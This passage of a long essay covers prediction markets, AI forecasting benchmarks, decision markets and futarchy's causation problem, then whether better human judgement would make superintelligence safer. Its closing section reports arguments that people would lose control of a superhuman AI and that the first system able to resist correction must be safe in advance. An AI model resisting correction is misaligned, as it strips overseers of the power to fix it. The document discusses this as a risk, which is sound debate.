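The extra money has not made prices uniformly accurate. Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 American campaign. They judged that 93% of markets predicted correctly on PredictIt, which tightly limits stakes, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most money. Some of the gap arose because the exchanges listed different questions. But prices for the same event also differed between exchanges, and traders with enough money should have closed those differences.

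Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as contracts neared closing. However, cheap contracts won much less often than their prices implied, and people who bought contracts below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Bookmakers have long known this pattern as the favourite-longshot bias. Anyone who reads a 5-cent price on Kalshi as a 5% chance will therefore tend to overestimate how likely the event is.

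People suspected manipulation in October 2024, when a French trader using several Polymarket accounts bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump and helped raise Trump's price well above what the polls suggested. The trader turned out to believe Trump would win. He had paid for private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and he made about $85 million. Observers can hardly tell a well-informed trader from a manipulator until the outcome is known.

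Polymarket settles disputed outcomes by a vote among people who own a particular cryptocurrency. In March 2025 the voters wrongly ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, and people who had bet correctly lost their money. Hanson had hoped that competition between judges would prevent such rulings, but traders on Polymarket can't choose another judge.

Insider trading is a more awkward problem because it makes prices more accurate. Shortly before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, someone used a new Polymarket account to bet that he would lose power in Venezuela, and won more than $400,000. If the bettor had secret knowledge, the bet moved the price towards the truth, but it could also have warned Maduro. Ordinary traders also have less reason to take part if they expect to lose to officials with inside information.

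Kalshi and a newer American branch of Polymarket operate under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives. Most people who say Polymarket mean its international exchange, which the CFTC doesn't regulate. Americans can reach that exchange by disguising their location, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Several states argue that contracts on sport are sports betting, which states can license and tax. In 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi and one in Maryland sided with the state. State regulators were still making that argument about sports contracts in September 2026.

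Only a small part of this trading could help a government or a laboratory make decisions. Sport accounted for about 79% of the money traded in June and July 2026, based on Pew Research Center figures. From July 2024 to April 2026, sport and cryptocurrency together made up 87% of Kalshi's volume and 59% of Polymarket's. That leaves at most 13% and 41% for everything else, including elections, the weather and bets on which words a politician will use in a speech. Most election contracts are bets on who will win, and knowing that doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

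These shares measure the money traded, though, not the number of questions. One per cent of July's volume would be $530 million, and the Iowa markets produced decent forecasts with accounts limited to $500. The exchanges could therefore run useful markets on thousands of policy questions if somebody wrote the questions clearly and paid people to trade on them, as Hanson proposed in 1990.

### AI forecasters

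AI systems have made forecasts much cheaper. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an answer from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Such systems usually combine several language models, which search for news, look up how often similar events have happened, and exchange arguments about the answer.

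Many researchers use ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, to measure how well AI systems predict. Half of the score comes from "dataset questions", which a computer generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and half from "market questions", which the institute takes from forecasting websites. In tests up to October 2025, superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and predicted that the models would catch up in November 2026.

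AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed parity for its own system, but described ForecastBench as relatively easy.

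Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises several objections, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. The institute estimates how they would have done on later questions by adjusting for difficulty, and acknowledges that this gets less reliable each year.

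The company also suspects the AI systems of copying. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a small forecasting forum, compared the 527 forecasters tested by August with the prices they had seen. None reliably beat the price, and 442 scored worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating it, so the suspicion of copying applies to people as well. A forecast that only matches a good price adds nothing for someone who can look up the price, though it suggests that the system won't use its information foolishly.

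Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but if the market price was 92%, their Brier score was only 0.0064 better than the market's, which isn't much evidence of better judgement.

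A separate contest on Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems during the same season, and the AI systems can't see their answers. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages for the team of AI systems:

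| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The AI team would score roughly −20 if it gave the actual outcome a 57% probability when the professionals gave it 70%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 69.8% against the same 70%, and a difference that small could easily be luck. In the summer, four of the ten individual professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so a buyer still has to choose a good system.

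AI systems also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, in a field of hundreds. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

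First place is limited evidence of forecasting ability, because the entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and the winner among hundreds of competitors is usually lucky as well as skilled. The developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months is also limited evidence, since people who tried the same thing and lost their money go unreported. But several kinds of contest have now produced similar results, and luck probably doesn't explain all of them.

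Most of the test questions are about whether something will happen. Someone choosing a policy also needs to know what will happen if they choose it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Newer systems have probably improved, but the institute hasn't yet measured by how much. It is also testing them on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

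### Further into the future

Almost all of this evidence concerns forecasts only a few months ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and bets on distant questions have the problems described earlier, including tied-up stakes.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen from about 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could from 60 days away. In Tetlock's earlier studies of political experts, accuracy dropped close to that of random guessing for predictions about five years ahead, as he and Gardner recount in *Superforecasting*.

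Some things change slowly enough to be predicted further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that an expert can recognise, while a state can collapse within months.

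Nobody knows how well AI systems predict events years ahead, because good ones haven't existed for long enough. One forecaster who works with them told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge on questions that span years. Researchers could try to find out sooner by building a model without any information about recent events and asking it to predict them. They would have to check the text they give it very carefully, since even a passing reference to a later event could give away the answer.

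### Forecasts about AI

Anyone preparing for superintelligence needs good forecasts of AI progress in particular, and on this subject people with excellent records elsewhere have done badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and related trends. By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

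| What the question measured | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. They overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would get and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so their caution didn't reflect general pessimism about technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individually, the forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more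 accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

More recent forecasts show the same tendency. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how well AI would do by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% by then and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was five problems out of 15, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three different problems between them.

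People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed forecasts that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved). It was too low for Cybench, which tests computer security skills (62% forecast, 82% achieved), and slightly too high for a test of fixing software bugs.

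The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenues of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI raised its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which they had given only a 30% chance. About a third as many Americans as they expected named technology as the country's most important problem. Benchmark scores usually follow a visible trend, while sales, dangers and public opinion depend on what people do with the models.

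The usual method of superforecasters may partly explain their failures in predicting AI. They start from how often something has happened before and adjust only slightly, which works well in politics because most things stay the same for months. In AI, people who simply assumed that larger models would keep improving have often been more accurate. Astral Codex Ten lists as a recent failure a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of famous mathematical questions, by the end of that year.

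Some of the experts quoted there think critics overstate this. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters will be wrong about mathematics, programming and reading at the same time, so a dozen bad forecasts may reflect a single mistake. On that view, forecasters were unlucky between 2022 and 2026 and may overestimate progress in the next period. But forecasters who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction should eventually change their method, and those who predicted the 2025 benchmarks well seem to have used a different one.

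Accuracy on short-range forecasts is no guide to whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other disasters by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

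## Decision markets and the use of forecasts by institutions

An ordinary prediction market gives one forecast, but someone choosing a policy needs one forecast with the policy and another without it. Hanson proposed a way to get both in his 1999 article "Decision Markets". In the abstract, reproduced in *Idea Futures Publications*, he argued that computers had made it much easier to find out what other people have said, but not what they know.

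### How a decision market works

Suppose a company's board is considering dismissing the chief executive. The board chooses an outcome it can measure later, such as the share price in six months, and opens two markets in that outcome. Trades in the first market count only if the chief executive is dismissed, and those in the second only if she stays. If traders expect a share price of $52 in the first market and $48 in the second, the board dismisses her. It cancels every trade in the second market and returns the money. Six months later, the contracts in the first market pay out according to the actual share price.

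Ordinary coupons can do the same job. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, slides for a talk, takes the question of whether moving American troops would lead to war. One coupon pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 if the troops move and there is a war. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 12 cents, the implied chance of war after a move is 12/40, or 30%. If the matching coupons for keeping the troops where they are cost 60 cents and 6 cents, the chance of war without a move is 10%. (The prices here are invented.)

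Hanson had many uses in mind for decision markets. According to conversation notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014), an aid organisation could compare water projects by how many deaths traders expected each to prevent. With enough money, he would also have opened markets on what each Fortune 500 company's share price would be if its chief executive left in the next quarter, and if they stayed.

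Hanson's most ambitious proposal was futarchy, a form of government that uses decision markets to choose policies (Hanson, 2013, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*). Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation. Traders then bet on how high the measure will be with and without each proposed policy, and the government adopts the policies that traders expect to raise it.

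The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people can separate values from beliefs so neatly. Someone may support a tax partly because it seems fair and partly because they expect it to work, and a welfare formula has to put a number on the fairness. Traders also have no reason to care about anything the formula leaves out. Most policies also have small effects on national welfare. If a new rule for dentists would raise it by a thousandth of a per cent, the difference between the market prices with and without the rule would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price fluctuations.

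### The causation problem

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and a country's welfare score will be 80 in good times and 40 in bad. A proposed policy would lower either score by 5. The country's leaders know which times are coming, but traders don't. Traders do know that the leaders adopt this sort of policy in 90% of good times and 10% of bad times, perhaps because it is expensive.

| Decision | Chance that times are good, given the decision | Score in good times | Score in bad times | Market price |
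|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 90% | 75 | 35 | 71 |
| Reject | 10% | 80 | 40 | 44 |

The first price is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 35 = 71, and the second is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44. The policy therefore appears to raise welfare by 27 points, although it lowers it by 5. Even a policy that lowered welfare by 30 points would appear to raise it by 2.

Nobody in this example has made a mistake. If the leaders adopt the policy, the score will be 71 on average, and a trader who sold at 55 because the policy is harmful would lose money. Statisticians write the price as *P(A|B)*, the probability of *A* given that *B* happens, but a decision-maker needs *P(A|do(B))*, the probability of *A* if someone intervenes to make *B* happen.

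Hanson discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, from the beginning. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, described it more generally. It became a public dispute only in 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight called it fatal in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The post imagines that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage Tesla. So the share price could be lower in the "fired" market even though firing him would help.

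### Following the prices automatically

Hanson's main reply is to take the decision away from people with private knowledge. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision-maker knows something that the prices don't reflect. In the example, if the leaders promise to adopt whichever option has the higher price, traders can no longer infer anything about the times from adoption. The prices are then 55 with the policy and 60 without it, so the leaders reject the policy.

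Dynomight answered with an example involving two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B lands the same way on every flip, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and cancel the bets on the other coin. A is the better choice, but if traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, they should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, everyone will buy it and the bet will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and people who bet on B will get their money back.

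*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market, and that traders soon bid coin B up to 90%. The final decision would still have been right, since everyone learned the truth about B a day before the market closed. Dynomight therefore suggested a harder version, in which the market is equally likely to close before or after the truth is revealed. A trader who pays 70 cents for B loses 11 cents on average if the market closes first. If the truth comes out first, the trader gains 30 cents if B is the heads kind and gets a refund if it isn't. The purchase is profitable on average, and traders break even at about 74 cents, so the market selects the worse coin whenever it closes first.

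The loss is only one percentage point with these numbers, but it can be much larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads kind, its break-even price would be about 62 cents, and the organiser would still flip it instead of A.

Critics of Dynomight's argument pointed out that nobody should push an option into first place merely because other people might know something. A buyer whose own bet determines which option is chosen can't treat the high price as a sign that someone else has investigated. This objection is right for the last trade before a known deadline, but in the harder version nobody knows which trade will be the last.

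In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (August 2025), Hanson accepted that both coin markets give misleading prices. He argued that this bias arises only when information arrives after people set the price but before someone decides. Organisers can avoid it by deciding at a fixed time, using prices from just beforehand. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can open a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. By his account these markets would be free of the bias, but someone has to pay for traders' attention every time.

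Automatic decisions also give traders a reason to influence which option is chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose option A has an 80% chance of success and its price is already 80%. Option B has a 70% chance, but its price is only 40%. A trader who honestly raises B to 70% earns nothing, because A wins and the organiser cancels all bets on B. If the trader raises B to 81%, B wins. With Hanson's market maker and the $100 setting used in the earlier examples, the trader makes about $15 on average. Someone who moved B back to 70% would also earn nothing, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

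Leaders who follow prices automatically must also ignore whatever they know that traders don't. In the example, they lose nothing by this because the policy is harmful in all conditions, but a government with secret evidence of an attack would be foolish to ignore it.

### Sharing what the leaders know

Another remedy is for the leaders to publish their private knowledge before trading starts. Traders would then compare 75 with 80 in good times, or 35 with 40 in bad times, and see a loss of 5 points either way. Hanson also suggests letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect their knowledge without an announcement.

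Publishing may be impossible if the knowledge concerns a military plan or a company's unreleased product. Letting insiders trade keeps the details private but may drive outsiders away. Neither method helps much with the Tesla example, because Denholm would be very unlikely to announce that she wanted to ruin Musk, and she might bet in whichever direction hid that aim.

Hanson thinks the bias is usually small. His example, which he says he designed as a worst case, is a chief executive whom a company ought to dismiss but would keep if it followed the prices. When he varied how the two possible share prices were related, following the prices rarely led to the wrong decision. This gives some reassurance about typical decisions, but how much depends on how often real leaders resemble the worst case, which nobody has measured.

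### Deciding a few cases at random

A third remedy comes from randomised trials, which solve the same problem in medicine. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes that the organiser choose at random 0.1% of the time and honour bets only in those cases. Traders can't infer anything about the times from a random choice, so the market prices in the example would be 55 and 60. In the other 99.9% of cases, the leaders can decide using both the prices and their private knowledge, and return everyone's money.

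The drawback is that the organiser must sometimes do what everyone expects to be worse. In the example, a coin toss gives an average score of 57.5 instead of 60, so tossing a coin once in a thousand decisions lowers the overall average by only 0.0025 points. But no government would go to war on a coin toss, and if traders know that it would never honour the result, the method fails.

Rare payouts also have to be large. If a market has a one in a thousand chance of paying out, a sponsor must promise $10 million to offer traders the same average reward as an ordinary $10,000 subsidy. The post suggests that an insurer could provide this for slightly more than $10,000. Alternatively, a sponsor could run 1,000 markets, honour one at random, and let traders use the same money in all of them. Commenters replied that traders would do better to buy government bonds, and that manipulation would become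 cheap. If a contractor staked $1 million on bets that would lose half of it on average if they counted, the expected loss would be only $500, because the bets would count only one time in a thousand. Other traders could profit by betting against the contractor, but they would need large sums too.

Randomising is easier when a random choice does little harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific studies would replicate, where the organisers could repeat only some of the studies. Its simplest rule gives each study a 5% chance of selection and multiplies winnings by 20 to make up for the cancelled bets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the random rule can favour promising options, as long as payments are adjusted for each option's chance of selection. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids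 random choices by asking experts to predict something related to the consequences that can be observed whichever option the organiser chooses. The forecasts are less useful when that relation is weak.

Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, since cancelling a change is usually safer than imposing one. One of his readers asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and in the worked example they would. If the market covers all rejections, its price rises only from 44 to 45.5, because few rejections are random. If it covers only random rejections, its price is 76, the average score without the policy in the cases where leaders wanted to adopt it. The figure for adoption is 71, so the comparison gives the policy's true loss of 5 points.

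Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can make honest bidding the best strategy in every case. If the organiser cancels a bet whenever the price is too low, the payout can't depend on what would have happened in those cases. Two people who disagree only about those cases should therefore bid the same amount, even though their overall estimates differ. The proof covers only a single market, so it doesn't rule out that two markets together could rank the options correctly. Both sides accept that randomising works in principle. In a post he updated in January 2026, Hanson wrote that theory could settle only so much and that he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

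### Trials with real money

The main trials have taken place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that share funds and govern themselves largely through software on a blockchain. MetaDAO, launched in November 2023, runs decision markets for itself and other DAOs. For each proposal, people trade the organisation's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a rule that compares average prices over the trading period and requires a 3% gap. The software then carries out the decision and reverses the trades in the other market.

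Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025), a report by a cryptocurrency investment firm, counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by early 2025. Trading since May 2024 came to $2.26 million in 10,318 transactions, which is tiny compared with the billions that people bet on sport. Sanctum, a finance start-up, attracted 1,648 traders to its first four decisions, although some may have hoped to receive free tokens for taking part. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says that six new projects sold tokens through MetaDAO in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO also began to set aside part of new projects' trading funds for their decision markets.

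In the best-known early dispute, a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy a large number of MetaDAO's tokens from its treasury at far below the market price, and put about $250,000 into getting the proposal passed. Other traders bet against him and it failed. Hanson's theory of manipulation predicts this result, but it was an easy case, because everybody could see that selling tokens too cheaply would hurt the other owners.

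Harder cases may need human judgement. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer could raise the pass price without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that people must screen proposals. MetaDAO has people who can do this, as Blockworks reports that any three of six key-holders can remove or cancel proposals in certain circumstances.

The token price is a convenient measure because most token holders care about it, but traders will notice only decisions large enough to affect it. Other organisations have tried more specific measures. In March 2025, Optimism, a blockchain network, began a contest in which people used play tokens to predict how much money various applications would attract. Butter's *futarchy today* (2024) calls this approach "metrics-driven" futarchy and mentions confounding as one reason to prefer it to using token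 prices. Nobody has shown that either approach led to better decisions than a vote would have, since nobody can observe what the rejected options would have done.

### Institutions that had forecasts

DAOs choose to use decision markets and write the results into software. Governments and companies have mostly treated forecasts as advice, and have often made decisions without them.

The Policy Analysis Market never opened. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded its development, and Hanson helped to design it. Traders would have bet on political stability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on combinations of events, such as the effect of moving American troops. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a market in terrorism. Sample screens on its website had mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow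 of Jordan's king. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, resigned within weeks, and officials learned that a forecasting project could end careers. The cancellation is not evidence about how accurate the market's prices would have been.

Companies could experiment with less publicity. In 2005 Google opened an internal market where employees bet play money on events such as product launches and could win prizes. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. Google's employees were too optimistic about Google, but the bias shrank as traders gained experience. Cowgill and Zitzewitz noted that businesses had still been slow to use such markets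 in making decisions.

American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared it with the agencies' written reports on the same questions and found the market substantially more accurate. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so the researchers asked other analysts to estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019) objected that some of the error might have come from those estimates. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed officials about the market and put much of the blame for its closure on bureaucratic obstacles.

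That same year, Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament without money or trading. *The Economist* reported in 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Those numbers show that officials were willing to make forecasts, but not whether the forecasts changed any ministers' decisions.

### Why forecasts go unused

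The simplest explanation for why institutions make little use of forecasts is that they are expensive to produce. Someone has to write questions, judge the answers and persuade busy people to take part. This mattered more when a good forecast required dozens of skilled volunteers. An AI system can now produce one for a few dollars. But producing the forecast was probably never most of the work. Officials also have to understand it and fit it into a decision, and that takes just as long when the forecast is cheaper.

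Many questions are also of little use to the people who receive the answers. A question needs a clear outcome and a deadline, so a tournament may ask whether a government will fall by June even though the minister wants to know how to prevent it. Decision markets would address this, so the causation problem matters in practice. Ford had another problem when it asked employees to predict which car features would do well in market research. Paying out on the real results would have revealed confidential findings, so the company changed the rules to reward traders for predicting the market's own final price. This gave them less reason to think about what customers wanted.

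The law explains the form of many prediction markets better than it explains why institutions neglect them. Gambling rules encouraged companies to use play money and prizes, and listed companies have to worry about employees trading shares on what an internal market reveals. But neither constraint prevents managers from consulting market prices. The law also can't explain why governments make little use of forecasting tournaments in which no money changes hands.

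Hanson has long emphasised a less flattering explanation, that managers don't want anyone to contradict them. If a market gives a project a 20% chance of finishing on time, its manager can't easily say later that nobody could have foreseen the delay. A confident promise may also help a manager win a budget or keep a team working hard. This would explain why accurate markets closed, and why organisations that ask staff for forecasts are less keen to publish them. The explanation is hard to test because few managers would admit to this motive, and an unused forecast looks the same whether the manager feared it or found it irrelevant.

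Managers may also distrust the prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran a laboratory experiment in which people playing managers could base decisions on a market. When some traders were trying to manipulate the price, managers made too little use of the information it still contained. When no one was manipulating it, the suspicion that someone might be still led managers to choose worse policies. Real managers would have better grounds for suspicion in a market where a few thousand dollars can move the price.

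These explanations call for different remedies. Cheap AI forecasts help if forecasts cost too much, and better questions help if forecasts aren't relevant. If managers avoid forecasts for fear of embarrassment, greater accuracy could make them more reluctant. An organisation could address this by agreeing what it will do at each market price before trading starts, when nobody yet knows whose project the forecast will count against.

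## Whether better judgement makes superintelligence safer

An organisation with good forecasts could use them to build superintelligence more carefully, or to build it sooner. Anyone who wants humanity to improve its judgement before building superintelligence has to show that the benefit of the extra care would outweigh the risk from the extra speed.

### Getting it right the first time

Engineers can normally learn from failure, as the designers of early aeroplanes did by examining wreckage and building better planes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a 2025 book that nobody would get this chance with superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect people to lose control of a superhuman AI by default. In the book, they compare the problem to launching a space probe,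 which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Researchers can practise on weaker AI systems, but the first system able to resist correction has to be safe before anyone switches it on.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) concludes that human intelligence amplification (HIA) should help more with building a safe powerful AI than with building a powerful AI of any kind. People who want any powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, but those who want a safe one may get only one attempt, so they have to work out the theory in advance and can't substitute experiments for extra brainpower.

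In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that people are especially prone to think they understand AI when they don't. He also argued that nobody could add safety to a finished design at the last minute, so researchers would have to start training years before anyone needed them. Noticing the limits of one's own understanding depends more on calibration than on IQ. On this argument, a short course in forecasting might do more good than a drug that improves memory.

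Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to assume people will solve the control problem, and that fear of a very improbable disaster shouldn't delay the benefits of AI. If early mistakes turn out to be small and reversible, people would gain through trial and error much of the understanding that tsvibt wants from cleverer people. But Agar's assumption is reasonable only if enough people work on the problem, and they are less likely to do so if they share his confidence.

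### Agreeing on rules and goals

Better judgement might also help societies to cooperate. tsvibt expects a cleverer and richer society to have more time and money for watching AI developers, and more skill at negotiating treaties. It might also have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of gifted people were already curing cancer. This last point isn't very convincing, because companies also want AI for being potentially cheap, tireless and easy to copy, and gifted people wouldn't give them those advantages.

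Even a world that agreed to proceed slowly would have to decide what a superintelligence should aim for. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same title), Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity's future might depend on "the initial conditions we create", particularly the goals that designers give the first superintelligence. If people had built one in 1750 and given it the moral beliefs of the time, it might have preserved slavery permanently. Today's moral beliefs probably contain errors that later generations would find just as obvious.

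Bostrom's 2014 book discusses a way round this. Designers could tell the system to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. If it worked, people would need only enough wisdom to describe the procedure, and could leave most of the moral philosophy to the machine. They would still have to decide whose wishes count and what to do when those wishes conflict, and a mistake about either could last just as long.

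Advanced AI might also supply some of the missing wisdom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, predicts that it will bring much better tools for cooperation and government, along with many new problems. Decisions that can wait for those tools need little preparation now, but people will have to decide how to build the first powerful systems, and who controls them, before the tools are available.

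### Augmenting people first

In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that enhancing people would be easier or safer than building a well-behaved AI, but he has since become one of the best-known supporters of enhancing people first. He and Soares call for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and suggest augmentation as a way to produce people clever enough to solve alignment. tsvibt describes augmentation as Yudkowsky's main hope once governments have secured a delay, and lists deference to Yudkowsky among his own reasons for supporting it. *New cause area*, a post from March 2026, also puts a pause first but argues that people still need a way to end it safely. It gives a rough guess that having highly amplified people in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, while acknowledging that some of its assumptions are questionable.

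Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, but someone would first have to make sure those systems were trustworthy. An augmented person has the advantage of starting out with human motives, although nobody knows how well those motives would survive an increase in intelligence far beyond the normal range.

tsvibt also offers a very short argument for amplification, which borrows Bostrom's "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so raising it would probably help.

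The first step is not obvious, since Dai supposed that the risk rises with ability before it falls. The coincidence is also not so strange. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which tsvibt collects arguments on the other side without endorsing them all, points out that institutions have adapted to people as they are. A rapid change in people's abilities could weaken whatever control those institutions have over dangerous technology.

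### How smarter people could make things worse

The main objection to amplification is that smarter people would also build AI faster. Bostrom accepts this in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he expects cognitive enhancement to speed up work on both building machine intelligence and controlling it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) lists drugs that improve thinking among developments that could bring AI sooner.

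Intelligence amplification may help capability research more than alignment research. *HIA and X-risk part 2* explains that capability researchers can run many experiments, see quickly what works and combine one another's ideas. Alignment researchers often make progress by showing that an approach can't work, and newcomers have to absorb those results before they can contribute much. A large number of slightly cleverer people would therefore help capability more than alignment, which needs a few people of extreme ability. Pay and prestige also attract people to capability research, and the post assumes that nobody could reserve amplification for people who promise to work on safety.

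Lawmakers would benefit less from intelligence amplification than researchers. They spend much of their time explaining problems, negotiating, and waiting for others to make up their minds, and greater intelligence doesn't speed this up much. If the method is genetic, most of them will also be too old to benefit from it. As a result, developers could find ways round the rules faster than governments could write them.

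The post compares people who gain intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control. One commenter, who assumed his own IQ was 145, remarked that millions of people are cleverer than he is and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. If high intelligence rarely leads people to work on the problem now, more of it may not help. tsvibt replied that his main uncertainty was probably how well amplified people would handle questions of strategy.

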